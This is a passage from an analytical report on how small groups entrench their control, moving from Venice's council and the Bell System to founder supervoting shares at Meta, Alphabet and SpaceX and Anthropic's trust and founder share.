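Over the next two centuries, control also narrowed within the nobility. Galleys were expensive, and rich families raised the money through marriages with one another. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 people from 17 families owned 38% of all galley shares. The families at the centre of this marriage network had also dominated the council before 1297.

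The documents are strong evidence that Venice's rulers entrenched themselves. It is less certain that trade caused this, because the evidence covers only one city, with no comparison to places that traded as much but stayed politically open. The old families changed the rules when they were losing seats, which suggests that a ruling group may try hardest to entrench itself when it is losing power.

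### The Bell System and atomic energy

Unlike Venice's nobles, who controlled the state, a company has to obey the government. The US government could force changes on the Bell System but for a long time chose mild ones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 the system's holding company, AT&T, controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from another Bell subsidiary, Western Electric, which used technology from the group's research arm, Bell Labs.

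In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department intervened on AT&T's side because it relied on Bell Labs, which also ran one of the main facilities for developing nuclear weapons. The Attorney General asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T sent a list in 1954. The consent decree of January 1956, a settlement that binds like a court order, contained similar concessions but had tougher terms on patents. AT&T had to license 7,820 existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications, but it kept Western Electric.

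Free licences increased invention, but not in the market that the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues compared Bell's patents with others of the same age and technical field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions that built on Bell's patents increased by 17%, mostly because of small and young companies, but there was no increase in telephone equipment. Rivals could use the technology to make telephones but could hardly sell them, because Bell's telephone companies refused to connect any that Western Electric had not made. An AI company that had to publish its research could similarly keep its lead if it alone controlled the computing power or access to customers.

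The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, after repeated complaints from competitors. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Defense Department and the Reagan administration pressed for a settlement. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to give way. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984.

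The new firms could buy equipment from any supplier. Western Electric's share of the local companies' purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% relative to similar technologies (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's patenting fell by about 24%, but Bell produced as many important inventions as before.

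The break-up came 35 years after the first lawsuit. Watzinger and Schnitzer count it as the only break-up of a monopolist in a century under the section of American law that forbids monopolisation. It also dealt with the company's control of a market rather than its managers' control of the company.

In atomic energy, by contrast, new people took charge but openness barely increased. During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, under General Leslie Groves. In 1945 the War Department supported a bill that would have let serving officers hold the top posts in a new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against it. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a joint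 committee of Congress supervised them. The commission took over on 1 January 1947.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and the production of nuclear material secret from the start, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it, and barred private ownership of the material. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, lost his position, but few people outside the government could learn enough to challenge his successors. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, after critics had complained for years that it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

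The transfer was legally simple because the Army already answered to the president and Congress, and the Manhattan Project had no founder who owned it or shareholders who could sue to keep it. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can replace the people in charge of its own project, but much weaker evidence that it could do so at a private AI company.

### An experiment on power and conduct

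Leaders may abuse power because power changes them or because selfish people are more likely to seek it, and historical cases cannot easily separate these explanations. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, addressed this by giving people power at random.

In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders, who alone decided how much real money they and their followers received. A leader with one follower could keep the default split, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points, which cost the follower 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option that gave them 150 extra points and cost their followers 180 in total. The table shows the estimated probability that a leader took extra money at the group's expense.

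| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, all the participants first said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% named the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions each. After the fifth, 72 of them received two more followers, and after the tenth they also received the more profitable selfish option. Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 47% of those whose power did not grow never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

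Leaders who scored high for honesty on a personality test made fewer selfish choices at first, but gaining more power still made them more selfish. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. Founders' sincere promises before they gain power may therefore be a poor guide to what they do afterwards.

However, some of the effect may come from other things the experiments changed, and not from power itself. In the second experiment, taking an extra 50 points reduced a single follower's total by 60, but reduced each of three followers' totals by only 20, so leaders may have felt that they were doing less harm to any one person. The fourth option also tripled what leaders could gain.

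The leaders were also anonymous students aged about 21, and their followers could not respond to them or remove them. No leader could lose the position or act to keep it, so the experiments are evidence about selfish conduct but not about entrenchment. They are most relevant to a leader who already faces no effective check.

### Missing cases and the conditions for failure

Ruling groups that lasted are more likely to have left records than a faction that took over a guild and fell apart within a year, so famous oligarchies make entrenchment look more common than it is. Shaw and Hill's study of large wikis may have the opposite bias, because a wiki whose administrators drove everyone else away would probably have stayed too small to enter their sample.

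A fair test of how often small groups entrench themselves would follow every group that held a strong position on a certain date, including those that later lost it. The Venetian council lists come closest to allowing this. Of the families with seats in the early 1260s, 29% had none thirty years later. A historian who began in 1323 would miss those families and see only a nobility that hardly ever lost its place. Nobody can estimate the rate without more records of this kind, but the known cases point to three conditions under which small groups have failed to entrench themselves.

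Opponents did best when they had a base that the rulers did not control. The printers' parties could rely on independent local unions. In 1032, Venice's merchants ended a line of doges that was hereditary in practice, at a time when trade was making many more of them rich. Endorsing the doge's documents was a mark of standing, and the number of people who did so had risen from 65 in 960 to 128 in 982. Boccono's revolt, by contrast, depended on surprise and ended when he lost it.

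Bell's competitors could not make it connect their equipment, but they could complain to a Justice Department that did not answer to Bell. Opponents of the Venetian closure had no independent authority to complain to, because the people they accused controlled the authorities. But legal independence is not enough if the government needs the company. The Defense Department sided with Bell in both of the Justice Department's antitrust suits, and the second might have ended as mildly as the first if William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, had been easier to persuade. An AI company that supplies the armed forces might get similar help.

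Some groups gained or held influence because others depended on their work. Puga and Trefler record one exception to the closure of Venice's council after the early fourteenth century. In 1381 the nobles admitted families that had made important contributions to the battle of Chioggia, in the war with Genoa. Scientists had some influence over the law on atomic energy because the government still needed people who understood the bomb. The printers' union was strong because of its members' skill, until computerised typesetting replaced most of their work and the union merged into a larger one in the 1980s.

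## Founder shares and voting control

Supervoting shares give Mark Zuckerberg control of Meta, and give Larry Page and Sergey Brin control of Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. At OpenAI, by contrast, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, its charter can divide the stock into two classes with the same claim on profits. The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. The founder keeps Class B shares, which have more votes each, typically 10 and sometimes 20 according to Fortune (2026).

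Suppose the company has N shares. The founder owns a fraction e of them, all Class B, and everyone else owns Class A. She has keN votes and the others have (1 − e)N. The N cancels, so her fraction of the votes is

v = ke / (ke + 1 − e).

She has a majority when ke is greater than 1 − e, which rearranges to

e > 1/(k + 1).

If every share carries one vote, a founder needs more than half the stock to hold a majority of the votes. If her shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, she needs more than 1/11 of the stock, or about 9.1%. With twenty votes per share, she needs more than about 4.8%.

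Selling new shares to raise money pushes a founder towards this threshold. If a founder holds 12 million ten-vote shares in a company with 100 million shares, and the company sells 20 million new Class A shares and later another 20 million, the founder's stake falls from 12% of all shares to 10%, then to about 8.6%.

| Class A shares | Founder's equity | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 88 million | 12.0% | 57.7% |
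| 108 million | 10.0% | 52.6% |
| 128 million | 8.6% | 48.4% |

She loses her majority partway through the second sale, when the other shareholders hold 120 million shares and have as many votes as her 120 million. But she will probably still win shareholder votes. If a tenth of the other votes go unused, she has 51% of the votes cast.

A founder who expects to fall below the threshold can also act to stay above it. The company can raise money by selling non-voting shares, or it can buy back Class A shares. The board she elected may be able to issue her more Class B shares. Outsiders cannot abolish her extra votes without her, because changing the charter requires a shareholder vote. At the extreme, founders can hold votes without any equity behind them, as with Anthropic's founder share.

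### Meta and Alphabet

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 2,196 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each, in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B stock, according to a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network (*Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). If he owned all of it and no other shares, he would have 13.5% of the equity and 60.9% of the votes. In that case, he could sell nearly a third of his stock before losing his voting majority.

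Other investors have asked Meta to end the arrangement. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The proposal won 26.5% of the vote in 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. Meta does not publish results by share class, so outsiders have to estimate how other shareholders voted. A proposal asking Meta to publish those results also failed.

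Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can together win any ordinary shareholder vote. Page had 27.4% of the votes in April 2026 and Brin had 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). If they disagreed on a vote, each would need support from the other shareholders, who have the remaining 47.3%.

Alphabet also has a third class of shares, Class C, which has no votes. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,456 million Class C shares, 45% of all its stock. Alphabet pays its employees partly in these shares, and in 2026 the board asked shareholders to set aside another 200 million for them. Each new Class C share slightly reduces the founders' share of the profits but not their share of the votes, so issuing them avoids the dilution shown in the table above. Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026) lists about 360 million Class C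 shares belonging to Brin. With his voting shares included, he owns about 5.9% of the company, and he casts a quarter of its votes.

The investors who proposed equal voting at Alphabet in 2026 claim that insiders' ten-vote shares were the main reason Class C shares were created despite other shareholders' opposition. If so, this was entrenchment in the strict sense, because the founders used their voting majority to make that majority harder to lose. The investors estimate that 98% of the votes from unaffiliated Class A shareholders supported equal voting in 2025, but the proposal failed that year and again in 2026.

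### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than that of any of these founders. SpaceX priced its initial public offering at $135 a share in June 2026 (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026). Its preliminary prospectus, filed eight days earlier, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82% (*Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The share counts in the prospectus imply that he owns about 46% of the stock, so he would be hard to outvote even with one vote per share. His extra votes matter most if he sells shares.

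The charter gives Class B shareholders, voting alone, the right to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of the eight. Only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds 91.6% of the Class B stock. Before the listing, pension fund officials objected that he could lose his job only by voting against himself (Fortune, 2026).

This separate vote lets Musk keep control with far less stock than the formula requires. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, so the class would shrink as Musk sold. Other people hold roughly 480 million Class B shares. If they kept these and SpaceX issued no new stock, Musk would lose his majority of all votes when his stake fell to about 12% of the company, but he would still hold most of the Class B stock until he owned less than 4%. Until then, he could choose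 most of the board, and nobody else could dismiss him.

The charter allows SpaceX to issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Class B shares also keep their ten votes each after some transfers to family members and trusts, so control could outlast him.

Shareholders who cannot outvote a controller usually turn to the courts. They can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, typically against its directors. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets listed companies set a minimum stake for bringing these suits. SpaceX chose the highest minimum allowed, 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Investors can pool their holdings to reach the minimum, but few groups would have enough shares.

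A group that reached 3% would face further obstacles. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. To win, the shareholders must show a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. SpaceX's bylaws send such disputes to the Texas Business Court, bar class actions and waive the right to a jury. If a court refuses to transfer a case there, the bylaws require arbitration.

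Courts may not enforce some of these limits. A federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company, but SpaceX concedes that its attempt to move federal securities claims into a state court is untested.

The bylaws also restrict shareholder proposals other than director nominations and procedural motions. Anyone making such a proposal must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together have about 18%, so nobody can reach 67% without asking Musk for his support.

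SpaceX's charter allows Musk to own competing businesses. He may also direct business opportunities to his other companies, which SpaceX lists as a risk to its investors. An AI project could therefore end up in a company where SpaceX's shareholders have no vote.

Voting control does not bind a regulator. In 2018 Musk settled a case with the Securities and Exchange Commission over his posts about taking Tesla private, and had to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. A regulator could in principle obtain a similar order at SpaceX, even if the Class B shareholders opposed it.

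### The controlled-company exemption

Stock exchanges normally require most of a listed company's directors to be independent of management. Nasdaq waives this rule for a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company also does not need fully independent committees for executive pay and director nominations, or annual reviews of those committees. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

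SpaceX plans to use part of this exemption. Its three-member pay and nominations committee includes the investor Antonio Gracias, whom the board does not class as independent. The board classes five of its eight directors as independent, so SpaceX would meet the ordinary rule on board majorities even without the exemption.

Zuckerberg's votes would qualify Meta for the exemption too, but Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a pay and nominations committee made up only of independent directors. Eleven of Meta's twelve board nominees were independent.

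The difference between the two companies matters less than it seems, because an independent director has no disqualifying ties to the company but may still owe the seat to its controller. Zuckerberg can vote out any Meta director who defies him. Independent directors cannot force a controlling founder to change course, but they can ask awkward questions, put their objections on record or resign publicly, and a founder who cares about the company's reputation may give way.

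### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes, and how much it protects outsiders depends on what triggers it. A clause tied to a date takes effect however well the founder is doing. One tied to the founder's death or departure lets a founder who never leaves keep control for life. A third kind takes effect when the founder's stake falls below a set level. A 10% floor at SpaceX, for example, would end Musk's extra votes long before his stake fell to 4%.

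SpaceX's rules set no date by which Class B shares must convert, and Class B shareholders keep their right to elect most of the board as long as any Class B share exists. Meta and Alphabet have no end date either, so investors keep proposing a limit of seven years, the period recommended by the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders.

Investors have the most bargaining power before a company lists, when they can refuse to buy. Afterwards, a founder with a majority of the votes can block any clause she dislikes. SpaceX's investors knew about Musk's powers before the listing, and the company still sold 555,555,555 shares. Some buyers may have thought his leadership justified accepting those powers, while others may have expected the shares to rise regardless of who ran the company.

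### What finance research has found

The standard economic objection to founder control is that a founder who owns a fraction e of the stock bears only that fraction of any loss she causes the company, but keeps all of any personal benefit, such as fame or influence. If a decision is worth B to her, she gains from it as long as it costs the company less than B/e. For a benefit worth $1 million, she would accept a loss to the company of up to $5 million if she owned 20% of the stock, $10 million if she owned 10%, and $20 million if she owned 5%.

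In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel conclude that the expected costs of founder control rise faster and faster as the founder's stake shrinks. They also examined the governing documents of American dual-class companies, which have two classes of voting stock, and found that in a substantial majority the controller could keep control with less than 10% of the equity. Many controllers own much more than the minimum they need.

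The calculation assumes the founder weighs money against personal benefits, though a founder may also care about employees or the public. It is still especially relevant to AI. If a founder greatly values directing a very capable AI system for reasons other than money, even a large financial stake may do little to restrain her.

Other research asks whether entrenchment lowers a company's value. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell built an entrenchment index that gives a company one point for each of six provisions:

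- a staggered board
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for charter amendments
- a "poison pill", which makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive
- "golden parachutes", which pay executives if they lose their jobs in a takeover

Companies with higher scores had lower market values relative to their assets, and their shares performed worse between 1990 and 2003. Another 18 provisions the researchers checked were not associated with either result. This is good evidence that investors put a lower value on companies with entrenched leaders, but weaker evidence that entrenchment caused the difference, because managers of struggling companies have more reason to adopt defences. Bebchuk, Cohen and Charles Wang later found that the link between scores and share returns disappeared after the 1990s, which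 they attributed to investors learning to price governance correctly.

The entrenchment index is a poor guide to Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell left dual-class companies out of their sample because shares with extra votes can entrench leaders even without the index's six provisions. Alphabet avoids the first provision, a staggered board, by electing all its directors every year, and it lets shareholders remove them without cause, but its founders have enough votes to decide the elections.

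In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar companies that had a single class of shares. The dual-class companies tended to be worth more when they listed, but this premium became a discount within about a decade. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), and also found that older dual-class companies fell behind on profit margins, innovation and labour productivity.

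A plausible explanation is that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, while the temptation to misuse control grows as she sells her shares. These averages support sunset clauses, but they do not predict how a particular company will perform. Google, for example, listed in 2004, and its parent Alphabet reports a total shareholder return of 204% over the three years to December 2025, higher than more than 90% of the hundred large American companies in its comparison group.

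### Protection from short-term pressure

Alphabet's board credits the founders' votes with some of this success. It argues that these votes shield the company from short-term pressures and let it pursue large, risky projects, including its early work on AI. Meta's board also says that its share structure lets the company focus on the long term.

The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a company wants to delay a model by three months for further testing, at a cost of $1 billion in revenue. Investors who expect to sell their shares within a year have little reason to accept the delay, and if they held most of the votes, they could threaten to replace the directors. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore them, which is an advantage when the founder is more cautious than the investors.

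Founder control is a drawback when the founder is less cautious than investors. A founder with enough votes to stop investors from cutting a testing budget can also cut it over their objections, and at SpaceX the founder's votes also protect him from dismissal afterwards. Some investors may have reason to be more cautious than a founder, because someone who owns shares across the whole economy could lose more from a serious AI accident than one company gains by releasing its model early.

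Meta's 2026 votes give some evidence of what its investors want. A proposal for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI won 10.2% of the vote. If Zuckerberg voted against it, about a quarter of the other votes, or slightly more, were in favour. Outside shareholders were therefore much keener on equal voting than on AI oversight. This lends the defence some support, since giving these investors more power would not necessarily have produced more oversight. But the proposal was about data, and a shareholder who thought the report unnecessary might still support spending on safety.

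Even if founders need protection when they spend money on safety, they do not need a majority on every question. A charter could give a founder a veto over cuts to safety testing but only ordinary votes on directors, mergers and pay. The veto could expire after seven years unless the other shareholders renewed it. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX give their founders general control with no end date, which is far more than they would need to protect safety spending.

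## Anthropic's trust and founder share

Anthropic's founders control most shareholder votes but not most of the board. The company listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with two special shares that have no claim on its profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust uses one to elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold the other through a company called Founder LLC and use it to cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic told investors this arrangement had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

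### Five classes of shares

The public can buy only Class A shares, one of five classes that NDTV Profit describes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, other insiders | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On limited matters |
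| F | Founder LLC | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |

Class N shares let business partners invest heavily without gaining influence over shareholder votes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon receive these shares. They generally turn into Class A shares when a partner transfers them to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could cast votes that Amazon could not. Class E shares give their holders votes but no money. Mowshowitz reports that an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity.

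According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, the number of votes attached to the founders' Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the vote. If the Class A shares have A votes in total, the Class F share has A × 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004 × A. The founders' holdings imply roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares, which would give the Class F share about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the founders would gain slightly more than a billion votes without buying anything. A founder with ordinary supervoting shares would have a smaller share of the vote after the same sale.

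The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of all votes, according to Financial Express. When all seven agree, they therefore have about 61% of the votes. If a fifth of the other votes went unused, the founders would have about two-thirds of the votes cast.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can make decisions that require only a simple majority, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions require more. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, has no vote in Founder LLC.

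If the founders cannot produce a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion, provided enough people take part. For example, three founders might back one board candidate and three another, while the seventh abstains. If the first candidate received 60% of the Class A votes, they would also receive 60% of the Class F votes. Other shareholders can therefore decide an election when the founders are deadlocked, although the founders themselves hold about 22% of the Class A votes.

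### The trust before the listing

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing powerful AI safely. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic needed billions of dollars from companies such as Amazon and Google, but did not want those investors to be able to make it cut corners on safety.

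Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and under the 2023 design the trustees elect their own successors. This keeps executives and investors from filling the trust with their allies. It also means that nobody outside the trust can ordinarily vote out a trustee who performs badly.

A large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who worked on it, writing in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They called this "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders from the trustees. The required majority was designed to grow over time, gradually entrenching the trust, because they thought the company's commitment should become firmer as its technology became more powerful.

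Critics doubted that the trust had any real power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a forum post, objected that Anthropic had not published the terms on which stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust, and had never publicly shown that the trust could do something stockholders opposed. The complaint about secrecy was fair, because the size of the required majority could determine whether investors needed the founders' support to overrule the trust. If the founders had held 20% of the votes at the time, investors could have overruled the trust without them under a 75% threshold, but not under an 85% one.

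The trust also gained its seats slowly. At first it could elect only some of the directors, and it was due to gain the power to elect a majority by 2027. By mid-2025 it had chosen two of the five, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. For at least its first two years, then, directors chosen by others held most of the seats and could have outvoted the trust's appointees.

The plan for a founder share emerged in 2026, after years of fundraising had reduced the founders' stake to a small minority. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that the founders would in practice keep the final say on strategy and leadership. On paper, this somewhat overstates their control, because the trust elects most of the directors, who choose the chief executive.

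### Dismissing the chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei, only the board could dismiss him, but on paper the trustees could bring that about through the directors they elect. The trust's majority on a board of seven is at least four directors, enough to dismiss him if all four agree. If one of them refused, the trustees could remove that person and elect someone else. The founders could not use the Class F share to interfere, because it does not count in votes on the trust's directors.

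However, the trust has only a narrow majority, with four of the seven seats. Mowshowitz notes that one of the four is "trickier" than the others. A condition that gave somebody else a say over one director could leave the trustees one vote short of a majority.

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. If he meant that Anthropic's directors could not suddenly dismiss its chief executive, that is wrong today, because the trust's directors have the votes to do it.

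The board might not dare to remove Amodei, because his co-founders run much of the company. His sister Daniela is its president and chairs the board. Tom Brown is in charge of computing power, Jared Kaplan is chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is chief architect. Christopher Olah leads research into how the models work internally, and Jack Clark leads the Anthropic Institute. If they left with Amodei, the board would have to replace most of the people who know how to run the company. In practice, the founders may therefore have much more control over who is chief executive than their formal powers give them.

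Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. KSL reports that Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption allows this because the trust elects most of the board. The trust still makes the final choice of its own directors, but an exemption based on outside control has given an executive a say in who supervises the executives.

### Electing the other directors

The founders win any contested election for the remaining seats, of which a seven-member board would have three. The Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes, so they lose to the Class F share even if they all oppose it. Anthropic warns buyers that they cannot change the result of such an election "regardless of how they vote". Four of the seven founders could elect a director against the wishes of the other three and every outside investor.

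Winning three board seats gives the founders a minority. The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three on any question, including who should be chief executive, but only if all four vote together. If they disagree, the founders' directors will usually decide the matter, because they need to persuade only one of the four.

### Changing the trust's powers

The trust has the votes to dismiss Amodei only while it has the right to elect most of the directors. Under Delaware's general rules, a change to the charter must start with the board, and a class of shares gets a separate vote on any change that would weaken its rights. These rules alone would protect the trust well. Shareholders could overrule it only with a special power that the company had already written into its documents, such as the 2023 failsafe.

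Mowshowitz concludes from a careful reading of the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Other accounts are compatible with this interpretation but do not confirm it. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, and NDTV Profit reports that employees with Class E shares can vote on limited matters.

How much such a power would weaken the trust depends on the threshold. For example, if Class F and Class A votes counted with their usual weights and employees had no separate say, the founders would hold 61% of the votes and could pass a change on their own at a 60% threshold. They would need another five or six percentage points at a two-thirds threshold, and another 24 at 85%. The trust would be almost worthless as a check on the founders at 60% and fairly strong at 85%. Class E votes complicate the calculation, because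 the founders would then have to persuade their staff as well as, or instead of, their investors.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to overrule the trustees has changed hands since 2023. The lawyers who designed the failsafe presented it as a protection for stockholders, many of whom would want a return on their money. The new version would rely on the votes of people who work at the company, with more weight for those who have pledged more of their wealth to charity. These employees may care more about safety than investors do, but the founders have authority over their jobs, so their votes are less independent than an outside shareholder's.

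The trust could then dismiss a chief executive who had lost the support of either the founders or the staff. It would struggle to remove one whom both supported, because they could strip the trust of its powers and reinstate him. But the trust's directors can dismiss someone at a single meeting, whereas a vote of founders and employees would take longer to organise, and the new chief executive would run the company in the meantime. The prospect of such a vote might still persuade the trustees not to act.

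### When the founders leave

The founders' voting majority has no end date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the Class F share after another 450 days, without paying for it. If the share keeps its votes throughout both periods, the last one or two founders could decide shareholder votes for nearly 18 months. The share can also end in other ways, for instance if Founder LLC dissolves.

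Five of the seven would have to leave before this process began. As they left, fewer people would be needed to direct the Class F share. Three could direct it when five members remained, and two could when three remained. The number of people who can decide a general shareholder vote could therefore fall from four to two without any change in the rules. Mowshowitz expects the share to end only well after the time by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world.

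Once the Class F share is gone, Class A shareholders elect the directors not chosen by the trust. The board also becomes staggered, with about a third of its seats up for election each year. Staggering adds little protection while the trust elects a majority, because a hostile buyer who won all the remaining seats would still be outnumbered. It would matter much more if the Class T share ended too, because it could then delay a takeover of the whole board.

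Even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission came to hold the Class T share, directors would still have to follow what Anthropic calls "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". The law limits this safeguard by giving directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion and letting only shareholders sue over how they use it.

If the founders left, the trust would become the most powerful body in the company. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees, so three people could choose most of the board if the trustees decide by simple majority. The trustees would also continue to choose their own successors. Unless another rule takes over, the trust would become harder to overrule at the same time, because employees' Class E votes expire along with the Class F share, and the founders and staff could no longer overrule it in the way Mowshowitz describes.

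So it matters who the trustees are. Anthropic wants them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such trustees might be better at spotting a dishonest executive than at judging whether a new model is too dangerous to use.

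### Shared power or seven entrenched people

Those who think the structure spreads power can contrast it with SpaceX, where only Elon Musk's own votes can remove him. Amodei has one vote in seven and needs three colleagues to agree before he can direct the Class F share. He must also keep the confidence of a board whose majority he does not elect. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, while Anthropic's plan would spread it among a close-knit group of executives.

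Their closeness weakens the argument. One of the three colleagues he needs could be his sister, and the others hold senior posts in a company that he runs. If founders had to keep their jobs to remain eligible to vote, a chief executive could change the balance of votes in Founder LLC by dismissing an opponent. However, the founders' wealth makes it easier for them to disagree with him. At the offering price of $83 a share, which Financer's *Anthropic IPO* reports, each owns stock worth about $20 billion. Unlike most executives, a founder dismissed for defying Amodei would still be extremely rich.

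A group of seven near-equals may also be hard to break up from within. In the model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, any majority can expel the rest, so four founders could expel the other three. But three of those four could then expel the fourth. In any group of four, one member would foresee this and refuse to take part, so the model predicts that nobody starts a purge. This protects each founder from the others but also makes the whole group more durable. The founders have stayed together for more than five years.

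For outsiders, this durability is the problem. No investor can dilute the founders' 50.1% or buy it from them. Anthropic acknowledges that the structure could discourage a takeover that shareholders might want, and warns in its prospectus that the founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders. Reuters' report in The Straits Times gives Meta as an example of what can go wrong when leaders can ignore shareholders. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, which activist shareholders had tried for years to raise at its annual meetings.

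The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Keeping the pledge would reduce a founder's stake from about 3.2% of the Class A shares to about 0.6%, so the founder would bear less than one cent of every dollar the company lost. That founder would have less reason to put profit before safety, but also less to lose financially from a bad decision. Founders may also keep the right to vote shares they give away. Amodei has permanent rights to vote 4.6 million Class A shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

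The seven founders are firmly entrenched as shareholders, because the other shareholders cannot vote to end their majority. They are less secure as executives, because the trust can have any of them dismissed. The argument that power is shared therefore depends mostly on the trust and on how easily the founders could overrule it.

The best evidence that power is shared would be for the trust to elect a director whom the founders openly opposed, and for that director to keep the seat. A long period without conflict would prove little, because the trustees might agree with the founders or be afraid to challenge them. If Founder LLC published its seven members' votes, outsiders could see whether they ever disagree. Repeated unanimous votes would suggest that Amodei's colleagues do not restrain him much, although they might do so in private before a vote.

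The choice of new trustees will also be informative, because people who have never worked for Anthropic or depended on its founders would be better placed to challenge the founders than former colleagues.

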